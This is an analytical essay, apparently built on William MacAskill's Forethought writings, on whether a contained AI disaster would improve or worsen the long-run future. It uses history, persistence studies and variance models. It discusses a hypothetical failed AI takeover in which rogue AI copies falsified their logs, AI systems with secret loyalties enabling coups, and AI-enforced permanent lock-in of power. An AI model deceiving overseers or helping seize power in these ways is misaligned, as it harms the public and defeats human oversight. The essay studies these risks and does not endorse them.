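The aftermath of the Second World War, which killed more than 60 million people, is the obvious counterexample to MacAskill's pessimism. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945. In December 1948 its General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention and, the next day, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which passed by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* also links wartime experience with rapid recovery, progressive taxation and reforms towards gender equality.

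A catastrophe can widen moral concern, at least in law, though Britain and France voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights while they still ruled large empires. The political effects of the Second World War depended much on who had won. The Allied victory brought democracy to West Germany, but it also let Stalin impose one-party rule on eastern Europe. Most of the new democracies formed in Europe after the First World War had collapsed by 1939.

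The lesson people drew in 1945 also mattered. The Holocaust had shown what denying a group of people any moral standing could lead to, and in response the Universal Declaration of Human Rights stated that everyone has rights. A failed AI takeover would seem to teach nearly the opposite lesson, that people had trusted outsiders too much.

### AI systems and their moral claims

None of the past disasters involved a nonhuman enemy, or an enemy that did much of its victims' office work. Survivors of a civil war know that their enemies can suffer, but nobody knows whether an AI system can. Past evidence can therefore suggest how attitudes might change, but not by how much.

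If some digital beings have moral claims, early decisions about their rights could affect most of the lives that will ever exist. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because software can multiply faster than people and live in more places. He thinks people would probably take AI rights too lightly even without a disaster, partly because companies that profit from owning AI systems will train them not to ask for rights.

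After the takeover attempt, people might extend their anger at the rogue copies to every AI system, much as terrorist attacks can increase hostility to whole outgroups. Any AI that spoke up for its own interests would seem manipulative, and legislators might permanently ban legal rights for AI systems. But the attempt would also show doubters that AI systems can have aims of their own. MacAskill points out that rights to decent treatment and to payment for work would give a misaligned AI less reason to rebel, so even frightened people might support these rights.

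Much would depend on whether other AI systems had visibly helped stop the attack, and whether investigators could reliably distinguish them from the systems that took part. MacAskill also warns that granting AI systems too many rights too early could make a takeover more likely. A refusal to grant rights that legislators had to review after ten years would therefore be much less worrying than a permanent one. The grid failure would probably change little here, because people would attribute it to faulty equipment rather than to a being with aims.

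### Trust in AI advice

MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because of distrust, bureaucracy and the speed of events. A disaster would make the distrust worse. Relying too little on AI advice would be a serious loss if good advice could help people notice their moral mistakes or find a treaty that both sides would accept.

Some of that distrust would be sensible. The copies in the takeover example falsified their logs, so people should lose confidence in any system whose work they can't check. The harm would come from treating all systems alike. Officials might ban AI advisers and face extremely complicated decisions with only their own staff. They might also settle on one approved model, whose hidden faults would affect every ministry.

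In the better case, officials would consult several models from separate developers and compare their answers. MacAskill proposes an independent agency that would rate models on whether they help people form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. Having this agency in place before the disaster could decide whether the better case happened, since few people would afterwards believe a new test from the companies whose models had just failed. It would also help if people had seen AI advice work during the emergency.

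### Blame for developers and rival states

The studies of war suggest that its effects depend heavily on whom people count as insiders. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often been on opposite sides of the civil war, people with more exposure to violence trusted others in their village less. Bauer and colleagues speculate that an attack from outside can instead strengthen a nation that already has a shared identity.

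An AI that attacked everyone could in principle make humanity feel like one group, because people could hate it without hating any nation. If Chinese and American engineers had hunted down copies of the AI together, the cooperation that war victims show towards their neighbours might extend across borders. But people might still prefer to blame the country whose company built the AI, and see the attempt as a foreign attack. Which reaction prevailed would depend largely on whether both countries had suffered and how quickly the developer's government had warned the other. The Medicare breach in 2026 suggests that a late warning can anger people more than the damage does.

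Anger at the developer might make citizens more determined to hold powerful companies to account. But it might also give a president a popular reason to seize a company and its models, including those that had behaved well.

### Surveillance and central control of computing

After the takeover attempt, governments would need to search computers outside large data centres as well as inside them. Inspecting data centres mainly affects companies, but searching every rented machine for hidden copies of the AI could expose the files of anyone who uses one. Fear of hidden copies would also make it easier to justify putting most of a country's AI chips under one authority.

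Central control would leave fewer AI systems free to rebel, but it would also make them more valuable to whoever gained control of them. MacAskill draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group might have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons. Seizing a state has required the obedience of many soldiers and officials, but a leader with AI to do their work could seize power even if they refused to help.

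In the better outcome, governments would track chips without reading private files, courts would have to approve wider searches, and the armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers. *Emergencies*, an earlier study by Bjørnskov and Voigt, found more harm to basic human rights where emergencies were easier to declare, which is a reason to require a legislature's consent. MacAskill would also make major new laws expire unless legislators renew them, though this is useful only if the legislators are still free to refuse. He cites Intelsat, a multinational satellite project that governments began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries outside the United States to join. Governments started negotiating permanent agreements after five years.

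Whether a country took the better path would depend mostly on what it had in place before the disaster, such as courts that a president must obey and rules on who may command military AI. As a rough judgement, suppose that without a disaster there is an 8% chance that, within five years, the leader of a democracy with leading AI companies would control its best AI systems with no effective check. Raising that by the 75% in Lührmann and Rooney's study gives 14%. Their figure may overstate the effect of emergencies, but no leader in their data could replace soldiers and officials with AI, so about 15% seems reasonable after the takeover attempt. After the grid failure, 10% is more plausible because there would be no enemy to hunt.

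## Judging how long the effects last

The washing-out objection is that a contained disaster could be terrible for the people who live through it and still make almost no difference to the long-run future, because its effects may all fade. For example, people who stop trusting strangers after a disaster may have trusting grandchildren, and a leader who seizes control of a country's AI systems may lose the next election. People who accept this objection usually make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent.

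The objection makes a large difference to the total loss. A 1% loss that lasted a million years would add up to 10,000 years' worth of value, but one that halved every fifteen years would add up to only about eleven weeks' worth.

The Black Death gives the objection some support. It killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350. It must have changed who was born afterwards, and so almost everything since, but nobody in 1350 could have predicted whether it would make the twenty-first century better or worse. The effects people might have predicted, such as empty villages and higher wages, had mostly gone within two or three centuries.

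In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill replies that past upheaval had particular causes that may end. Rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that were certain to carry out their wishes. Plagues, inventions, rebellions, foreign armies and the rulers' own mistakes also upset their plans.

### What could stop the fading

Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then put it in charge of military and police robots. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack would destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask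 what they meant. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

Very long lives would remove another source of change, since death has so far limited how long any tyrant could rule. Digital minds do not age, and medicine developed with AI might greatly extend human lives. In MacAskill's example, Stalin has an AI in the 1950s that closely imitates him, and he puts a copy of it in every Politburo seat and every police and army post.

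Rulers have also never been able to determine what the next generation believes, but most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. A dictator could do without secret police by creating a population that sincerely approved of the regime. Even without a dictator, people might give their successors the moral opinions of the day and so lose whatever progress comes from the young disagreeing with the old. Some might also alter their own minds, for instance by making a political loyalty unshakeable to prove it.

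A government with no rivals would have less disruption from outside, because no one could conquer it and it would face little pressure to reform. A world with several powers could be just as stable if defence became much easier than attack. The first settlers of a star system, for example, could keep it indefinitely if nobody could take it from them. This could matter sooner than it seems, since MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies would take only as much energy as the sun gives off in minutes or hours.

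Nobody has built any of this, and MacAskill is not confident that anyone will. A reader commenting on his summary of the argument, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, objected that several immortal powers with conflicting values might keep competing, so natural selection would continue to change them. A lasting advantage for defenders would answer the objection, but castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way past them.

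A failed takeover attempt might delay lock-in through AI enforcement. An AI-enforced constitution requires AI that reliably keeps the goals people gave it, and the attempt would show that at least one developer could not build such AI. But the attempt could also hasten lock-in through concentrated power, because it would give frightened governments a reason to bring AI chips under central control.

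### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler does not need all these technologies at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can at first guarantee their hold on power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come long before anyone is able to secure power forever.

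Longer terms are not enough to keep leaders in power permanently, because the risk of losing power must also fall. Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each term. Ten terms, each twice as long as the one before, would last more than 10,000 years, and the leaders would have a 35% chance of surviving them all. But if the risk stayed at 10% per term, they would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

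Incumbents have often tried to entrench themselves. MacAskill cites the crusade Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would have even more reason to keep power, since they would enjoy the benefits themselves. Entrenchment can also serve better values. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the very long run, if AI-enforced institutions one day preserve the liberal principles they wrote into the constitution.

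In the takeover example, two years of emergency powers could help a president stay in office afterwards. A president who controlled the best AI systems during those years could use them to find opponents, draft favourable election rules and replace reluctant officials. The emergency might be over before anyone noticed that the president had secured another term.

### The same disaster, early or late

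A disaster's influence therefore depends on how much of its effect remains when lock-in comes. Suppose that it makes people less willing to cooperate with foreigners, and that half of this shift disappears every h years. If a lock-in comes T years after the disaster, the share of the shift that remains is

2^(−T/h).

| Half-life of the shift (h) | Left after 5 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 60 years |
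|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 15 years | 79% | 40% | 6% |
| 50 years | 93% | 76% | 44% |

If the shift caused by a disaster has a half-life of fifteen years, almost thirteen times as much of it remains after five years as after sixty. So the same disaster would matter far more if it happened shortly before a lock-in than long before one.

Nobody knows T, the time until lock-in. In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. An intelligence explosion could lead to lock-in soon afterwards, though the two are not the same. If lock-in is equally likely to come after 5, 20 or 60 years, the average share of a disaster's effects remaining at lock-in is 42%. Using the average time, about 28 years, in the formula gives only 27%. Early dates count for more than the average time suggests,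 so even a modest chance of early lock-in can make a disaster's effects important.

The formula leaves out several things:

- It gives the share of a shift that remains, not its size. If a disaster hardly changed anyone's attitudes, 79% of the change is still hardly anything.
- It assumes steady fading. Some changes fade quickly at first and then level off, while others grow or provoke a backlash that reverses them.
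- It treats T as independent of the disaster, although a pause in AI development could delay lock-in and an emergency government could hasten it.
- It counts everyone's attitudes equally, whereas a lock-in might depend on a few hundred officials and engineers.
- It ignores what a shift does before it fades. Distrust that lasts only three years could still wreck a treaty, and the two countries might never get another chance to agree one.

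A shift can also become dormant for a long time and return when conditions change. A half-life can't represent this pattern, and German history may contain an example of it.

### Six centuries of persecution

When the Black Death reached Germany, many towns accused their Jewish residents of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while others did not. *Persecution Perpetuated*, by Voigtländer and Voth, examines whether the towns that committed these murders were also more violent towards Jews almost 600 years later. It compares places where Jews had lived both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars.

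| What happened in the town | With a Black Death pogrom | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns (19 of 232) | 1.1% of towns (1 of 88) |
| Average Nazi vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Attack on the synagogue in 1938, where there was one | 93.8% of towns | 79.1% of towns |

The first comparison is fragile because only one town without a medieval pogrom had one in the 1920s. Two more such towns would have tripled the rate to 3.4%. But the other measures and comparisons between near neighbours show the same pattern. In 1928, the Nazis won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim, which had a pogrom during the plague, and 1.6% in Königheim, six miles away, which did not.

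Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved in or married into them. Local customs may have helped to keep the hatred alive. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf, for example, celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jewish community every year until 1968. The link with the Middle Ages was weaker in trading cities and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Even among towns with a medieval pogrom, more than nine in ten had none in the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth think that local hostility led to violence when a national shock, first the plague and later defeat in the First World War, made attacks easier.

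The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that studies of this kind can establish so much. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other, so 300 towns may provide far fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence. Two things that both vary from north to south will also appear connected even if neither affects the other. Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* showed that ordinary methods find impressive links between sets of random numbers spread realistically over a map. In Kelly's *Understanding Persistence*, basic checks typically cut the effects reported in 25 leading studies by more than half.

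In a later paper with the same title as the first, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics. A common test found a statistically significant link between the two about 38% of the time, rather than the expected 5% or so. They then applied stricter methods to 30 published studies, and only two remained significant at the usual 5% level. One of the two concerns the Spanish Inquisition, which lasted for more than three centuries. For the German study, the probability of finding a link that strong by chance rose from 1.2% to 7%, which was still among the better results.

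Conley and Kelly stress that a failed test means only that the available data cannot settle whether there was an effect. Given the comparisons between neighbours, the German result is still more likely than not to be real, but it is poor evidence that attitudes generally last for centuries. Researchers also have more reason to look for a medieval hatred that survived than for the many that disappeared. The study of trust after the 1918 influenza may have similar weaknesses.

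The doubt matters less if lock-in is near, because a change in attitudes would then have to last only ten or twenty years rather than six hundred. Researchers in Sierra Leone could still measure the effects of wartime violence eight years later. A half-life of fifteen years is a reasonable guess for attitudes after the takeover attempt, though anything from five to fifty years would be defensible.

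### Temporary powers that stayed

Laws probably last longer than attitudes. In close American state referendums since 1900, nearly 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force a century later, compared with nearly 40% of those that barely failed. Voters were almost evenly divided on both groups, so popularity does not explain the gap. The most likely reason is that people lose interest after the vote and nobody reopens the question.

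Emergency laws seem to be an exception, because many have an expiry date. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, described the powers as draconian and unprecedented in peacetime. They were to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

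The powers were meant to last six months, but Parliament approved every renewal for 26 years. In 1976 it passed a new version of the law that needed renewal only once a year. A 1984 version had a final expiry date after five years, but its replacement in 1989 had none. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the powers permanent and extended them to terrorism of every kind, although the Irish Republican Army had been on ceasefire since 1997.

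The United States also renews emergency declarations routinely. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019.

A politician who votes against renewing a power will be blamed if an attack follows, but faces little risk in renewing one that nobody needs. Small differences in the chance of renewal greatly change how long a power lasts. With annual votes, a power has a half-life of less than seven years if legislators renew it 90% of the time, and 69 years if they renew it 99% of the time, which is longer than the half-life of many ordinary laws.

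Expiry dates do sometimes end emergency powers. In 2006 the UK Parliament let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge, subject to annual renewal. In January 2011 a new government let this power lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days. The police had not held anyone for longer than that since 2007, and ministers could give up the extra fortnight without losing their other powers. This suggests that legislators should vote on each emergency power separately and see a record of how often officials have used it.

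### Commitments that reopen the question

MacAskill wants major new laws to expire after perhaps twenty years unless legislators renew them. In his essay for Forethought on practical steps, he quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Because AI may compress decades of change into a few years, MacAskill suggests the limit could instead be a certain amount of computation. He thinks temporary commitments make most sense where people do not yet know enough to decide well, as with AI rights, the ownership of resources in space and the control of any national or international AGI project.

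His precedent, the satellite organisation Intelsat, set an expiry date for its first rules and also required talks on their replacements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5%. In exchange, it had to call a conference to negotiate permanent terms. The governing committee had to report on the alternatives beforehand, and every member could take part in the talks, which began in 1969. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company.

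Members therefore chose between alternatives instead of simply voting to renew. The United States also had a reason to keep its promise, because a worldwide network needed ground stations in other countries. A government with far better AI than anyone else might not need its partners' consent, and could delay or ignore the conference.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Its draft treaty would give the United States 52% of the votes, but only under interim terms. Permanent terms would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. All the founding members would hold switches that could shut down the project's data centres, which would give the smaller members some leverage when talks on the permanent terms began. The five-year period is the weak point, because if AGI led quickly to much more capable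 systems, whoever controlled the project might secure their position before the talks were over.

Expiry dates can also end good rules. A limit on training dangerous models might lapse when people had forgotten why they wanted it, but a company that stood to gain billions of dollars still wanted it to end. After the takeover attempt, legislators would do better to make powers over people expire quickly but keep limits on dangerous AI until an independent review found they were no longer needed.

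## Measuring how much stays open afterwards

Even if the effects of a disaster last until lock-in, they may determine only a little of what happens afterwards. A disaster could make dictatorship somewhat more likely for a million years, yet someone who knew the disaster was coming might be almost as unsure about the far future as someone who did not. We can measure the difference in their uncertainty using long-run variance, the spread of values that the future might still have.

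### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Let V be the value of the long-run future, and let X be something nobody knows yet, such as whether a contained AI disaster will happen. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides the variance of V into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X]).

Here E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given". E[Var(V | X)] is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once people know X. Var(E[V | X]), the variance of the conditional means, is the part that learning X resolves. It measures how far apart the average futures are with and without the event. If the future would be equally good on average whether or not the disaster happened, learning whether it happened would not reduce the uncertainty on average.

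Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future has a 25% chance of permanent catastrophe, worth 0, a 50% chance of being mediocre, worth 40, and a 25% chance of being near-best, worth 100. The mean is 45, and the variance is

0.25 × 45² + 0.5 × 5² + 0.25 × 55² = 1,275.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a contained disaster, which would frighten people into taking more care. If the disaster happens, the chances become 15%, 50% and 35%, and the mean rises to 55. For the overall chances to stay the same, the mean without the disaster must be 42.5.

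| What people learn | Mean if it happens | Mean if it does not | Variance resolved | Share of 1,275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the contained disaster happens | 55 | 42.5 | 25 | 2% |
| Whether permanent catastrophe happens | 0 | 60 | 675 | 53% |

With these numbers, the variance after the disaster is still 1,275. People would have reason to expect a better future but would be no surer what it would be like.

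The contrast does not depend on the exact size of the shift. To resolve 675, a disaster with a 20% chance would have to raise the mean to about 97, which would make a near-best future almost certain. No past disaster suggests an effect that large. But variance squares every distance, which makes modest shifts look smaller than they are. The disaster resolves only 2% of the uncertainty even though it raises the expected value of the future by more than a fifth.

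### What the response can close

The same disaster could lead to quite different odds, depending on how people responded. In the table, a poor response is one that weakens democracies and leaves the next AI system no safer. A rigid world order is a single authority that prevents most catastrophes and most improvements.

| Situation | Catastrophe | Mediocre | Near-best | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
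| Before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen | 25% | 50% | 25% | 45 | 1,275 |
| After it, with a good response | 15% | 50% | 35% | 55 | 1,275 |
| After it, with a poor response | 30% | 55% | 15% | 37 | 1,011 |
| After it, with a rigid world order | 5% | 90% | 5% | 41 | 259 |

The poor response leaves about four-fifths of the original variance, while the rigid world order leaves only a fifth. So even a contained disaster can lead people to close off most of the futures it left open.

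MacAskill and Assadi describe a similar choice in their Forethought paper. In their example, terrorists have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. But that government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make every later period 5% less valuable. Forming it would therefore give up 5% of the future's value to avoid a 1% chance of losing all of it.

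They separate the two effects with a formula. If P is the chance of avoiding permanent catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when people do avoid it, a change from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ alters the expected value by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The rigid world order raises P, the chance of survival, from 75% to 95%, which adds 12 points to the mean. But it also lowers K from 60 to about 43, which subtracts 16, so the mean falls by 4 overall.

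An average over possibilities can hide this kind of lock-in. Suppose everyone knew from the start that there was a 10% chance of a rigid order with these odds. Finding out whether it would happen would resolve less than 2 of the 1,275 units of variance, because its mean of 41 is so close to 45. But if it did happen, the variance would drop by 80%. To judge a disaster, one needs to know both how much uncertainty it resolves on average and how much would remain after each likely response.

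### How much depends on survival alone

The 53% figure depends heavily on how good a mediocre future would be. If it were worth 100, the same as the near-best one, learning whether permanent catastrophe happens would resolve all the variance. If it were worth only 5, learning this would resolve about 14%, and most of the uncertainty would be about what survivors do with their future.

Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for thinking so. One is that any reasonably good civilisation might drift towards the best one. They object that an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or choose never to find out.

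There may also be a limit to how much value is possible, and a happy, free society of a hundred billion people might already be close to it. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach, but well above what people have today. Even then, a limit on how good things can get doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can get, so futures full of suffering could still differ enormously.

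The remaining possibility is that the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than nearly all others, which would make most surviving futures almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They point out that groups with different values might divide space between them, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group held. This seems their strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on any view about what is best. It also means a disaster could change the long-run future just by changing which groups are powerful when space is divided.

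### What takeover and extinction leave open

Assigning a value of 0 to every permanent catastrophe is convenient but doubtful, since nobody knows what AI systems would do with a civilisation of their own. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* describes "truly massive uncertainty" about the values of future AI systems. It suggests that these values will probably be better by human standards than an average person's, but will also vary more. But a takeover would be evidence that the systems' values were among the worse ones.

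Suppose that three-quarters of the AI civilisations that might follow a takeover would be worthless and a quarter near-best. The mean after a takeover would be 25 and the variance 1,875, so people would be less sure of the future's value than before. If every permanent catastrophe were a takeover of this kind, learning whether a takeover happens would resolve only about 18% of the original variance.

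This is a good objection to the claim that a takeover settles most of the long-run future, but variance measures how unpredictable the future is, which may be quite different from how much people can still change it. The survivors of a takeover might not know what the AI systems valued, but they would have no way to change those values, and might find out what they were within months. After a contained disaster, much of the uncertainty is instead about decisions that people have yet to make.

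Extinction might also leave a lot open. Another species might rebuild civilisation, and if none did, aliens might arrive. If we take MacAskill's odds for each as 50%, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would take humanity's place. He says in his Forethought essay that if that civilisation were as good on average as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

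In the invented model, the chances after extinction would then be 25% for an empty future, 50% for a mediocre one and 25% for a near-best one, the same odds people faced at the start. Learning whether extinction happens would resolve about 4% of the variance, only slightly more than learning whether the contained disaster happens.

That result depends on whether the replacements exist. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which MacAskill cites, starts from the idea that advanced life requires several very unlikely steps. If so, most of it should appear much later than humanity did, on planets whose stars last far longer than the sun. The paper explains humanity's early arrival by supposing that some civilisations expand quickly and fill the space where later ones could have evolved, so only early arrivals see an empty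 sky. In its model, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give reasons to doubt that there are other civilisations to meet. Multiplying best guesses, the usual way to estimate the number of civilisations, hides how uncertain each guess is. In their illustration, nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a galaxy with about a hundred civilisations and almost no chance of being empty. Drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. When they recombined published estimates in a similar way, they found about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. They think the true uncertainty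 about how life begins is much wider than those estimates imply.

Hanson's group offers an explanation for humanity's early arrival, but that arrival is less surprising if life needs few unlikely steps and long-lived stars are poorly suited to hosting it. The disagreement has a modest effect here, since halving MacAskill's probability for aliens, from 50% to 25%, lowers the overall chance of a replacement only from 75% to about 63%.

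His figure for other species matters more, but he cautions in a note to the Forethought edition of the essay that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. He says in another note that an AI civilisation that had killed humanity would plausibly keep aliens out. After the kind of extinction that AI is most likely to cause, the long-run future would therefore again depend on what the AI systems valued.

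How much stays open also depends on whose achievements V includes. If V covers only humanity and its descendants, as Ord's curve does, extinction leaves nothing open. Extinction leaves much open only if V also includes the achievements of raccoons' descendants or of aliens.

### A third of the variance in one century

MacAskill expects a fall of about a third this century, which would be 425 of the 1,275 in the invented model. He thinks more than half of that fall would come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover, such as a global concentration of power, AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, or the first claims to other star systems.

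Extinction and takeover would thus account for less than a sixth of the total, far below the model's 53%. The gap could close if the chance of permanent catastrophe were about 4% instead of 25%, or if surviving futures differed more than 40 and 100 do. MacAskill's reasoning relies on the second change. He thinks human-directed futures that seem equally easy to imagine today probably vary dramatically in value.

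He gives no calculation for the one-third estimate, so it is best read as a considered guess. If humanity lasted a million years and every century resolved an equal share of the variance, this century's share would be 0.01%. His estimate is more than three thousand times that, though it still leaves two-thirds of the variance to be resolved later.

A contained disaster this century would happen while people were making many of these decisions. If it also changed who writes a constitution or who gets to claim a star, that effect could be larger than the 2% it resolves directly.

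*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that events this century could have very long-lasting effects but objects that MacAskill has not shown whether those effects would be good or bad. Narrowing the range of futures might hardly change their expected value. Immortal rulers, for example, might learn from their mistakes and grow wiser than mortal ones. The objection is fair about immortality, but MacAskill gives a reason to expect dictatorship to be bad. The people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and as dictators they would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them.

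### When the danger comes back

A permanent catastrophe usually remains possible after a contained disaster, too. Suppose AI systems make ten independent takeover attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The 25% chance of permanent catastrophe in the invented model is closer to the 27% chance that at least one of three such attempts would succeed.

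If a successful attempt makes the future worth 0, and surviving all ten leaves it worth 40 or 100 with the same two-to-one odds as before, the mean is only 21. The variance is about 1,100, so the future is nearly as open as it was in the original model, but much bleaker. Learning how all ten attempts end would resolve about 75% of that variance, even though no single failure would resolve much of it. Learning how the first one ends would resolve about 4%.

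The 65% depends on the chance of success staying the same and on each attempt being independent of the others.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 65% |
| 10% at first, then halving after each failure | 19% |
| Rising steadily from 2% to 20% | 69% |
| Either 1% every time or 19% every time, equally likely | 49% |

The second row describes people who learn a great deal from every failure, and the third describes AI systems that improve faster than human defences. In the last row, nobody knows at the start whether the defences are good, and the average chance of success on the first attempt is still 10%. The total is lower than 65% because the successes are concentrated in the world with bad defences, and further successes in the same world don't raise the total.

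The difference between 65% and 19% comes entirely from what people do between attempts, and it is much larger than the effect of any single failure by itself.

### The hinge of history, and when to spend

These results bear on the hinge of history hypothesis and on the practical question of whether people who want to help the far future should spend their money now or save it. MacAskill favoured saving in his 2020 paper. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and later generations will probably know better how to use it. He argued that if one person has a 60% chance of spending a sum well and a later person has an 80% chance, the first should pass the money on, other things being equal.

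He also argued that the evidence for the hypothesis was far too weak. Raising a hypothesis's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires evidence that favours it by about 10 million to one. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance favours its hypothesis by about three to one. The case that we live at the hinge rested on informal arguments about the future.

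The invented model supports Mogensen's objection that MacAskill's argument takes a vast future for granted. Assuming survival removes the 675 points that depend on whether permanent catastrophe happens. Those points are more than half of what is at stake, so a hypothesis about how decisive the present is should not start by assuming survival.

Mogensen also found the line between spending and investing unclear. If someone pays lawyers today to draft an AI treaty that governments might adopt after a disaster, the money is spent now but the benefit comes later, if at all. If every use of money for the sake of the distant future counts as investment, then people who care mostly about that future should always invest, by definition.

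MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted arguments from broad historical patterns, like his earlier one, with arguments from how a particular development works. He had been informally tracking which kind predicted better, and found that arguments about how a development works had done so for the early spread of Covid-19, the timing of vaccines, solar power and AI progress. He also gave a reason to think that the next five to ten years are special. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

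The record of predictions is weak evidence, as he partly admits. He wished he had kept it more formally, and he said that superforecasters do not share many of his present views. The argument about investment is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting record. But it is evidence for unusually fast AI progress, which does not by itself give people much influence. In the 2020 paper, MacAskill distinguished a pivotal time, when a great deal depends on what people do, from an influential one, when they also know enough to do it well. A hunter-gatherer who unknowingly had the power to redirect all of history lived at a pivotal time but had little influence in this sense.

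The one-third estimate suggests that this century is pivotal, but it does not show that people should spend everything now. If two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100, a much larger sum might do more good then, depending largely on whether people can still influence what remains. Money invested at 5% grows to about 2.7 times its original value in twenty years. If each pound would still achieve as much, waiting is better unless there is more than a 62% chance that by then it will be too late to change anything. For a five-year wait, the threshold is about 22%.

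However, a pound will achieve more at some times than at others. In the invented model, a good response to the disaster leads to a mean of 55 and a poor one to a mean of 37. That 18-point gap is larger than the 12.5-point gap between having the disaster and not having it, so the months after a disaster could be among the most influential. But governments responding to past disasters relied heavily on proposals that already existed. A donor who expects a contained AI disaster within twenty years should therefore pay for draft laws and inspection methods now, and keep some money ready to spend within weeks.

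## Weighing the net effect on the long-run future

A failed takeover attempt is bad news however people respond, because it shows that someone has built an AI willing to try. But the danger existed before the attempt exposed it, and the response might reduce it. To judge whether a disaster has made a good future more likely, we have to separate its effects from the danger it revealed.

### What a disaster reveals and what it changes

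Suppose there is a 40% chance that making advanced AI safe is hard. People have a 50% chance of seeing a failed takeover attempt if it is hard, but only a 10% chance if it is easy, because an attempt would then require an unusually careless developer. The overall chance of seeing one is 26%, of which 20 points come from the hard case. Someone who sees a failed attempt should therefore raise their estimate that the problem is hard from 40% to 77%, while someone who sees none should lower it to 27%.

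If the risk of permanent catastrophe is 60% when the problem is hard and zero when it is easy, the estimated risk starts at 24%, and news of the attempt raises it to 46%. If the response then cuts the risk by a third, the estimate ends at 31%. The world looks more dangerous than it did before the attempt, although the response has made it safer. Comparing worlds that had an attempt (31%) with worlds that did not (16%) would be just as misleading, because the problem is hard in more of the worlds that had one. The right comparison is with the same world, with equally dangerous AI, but without the attempt.

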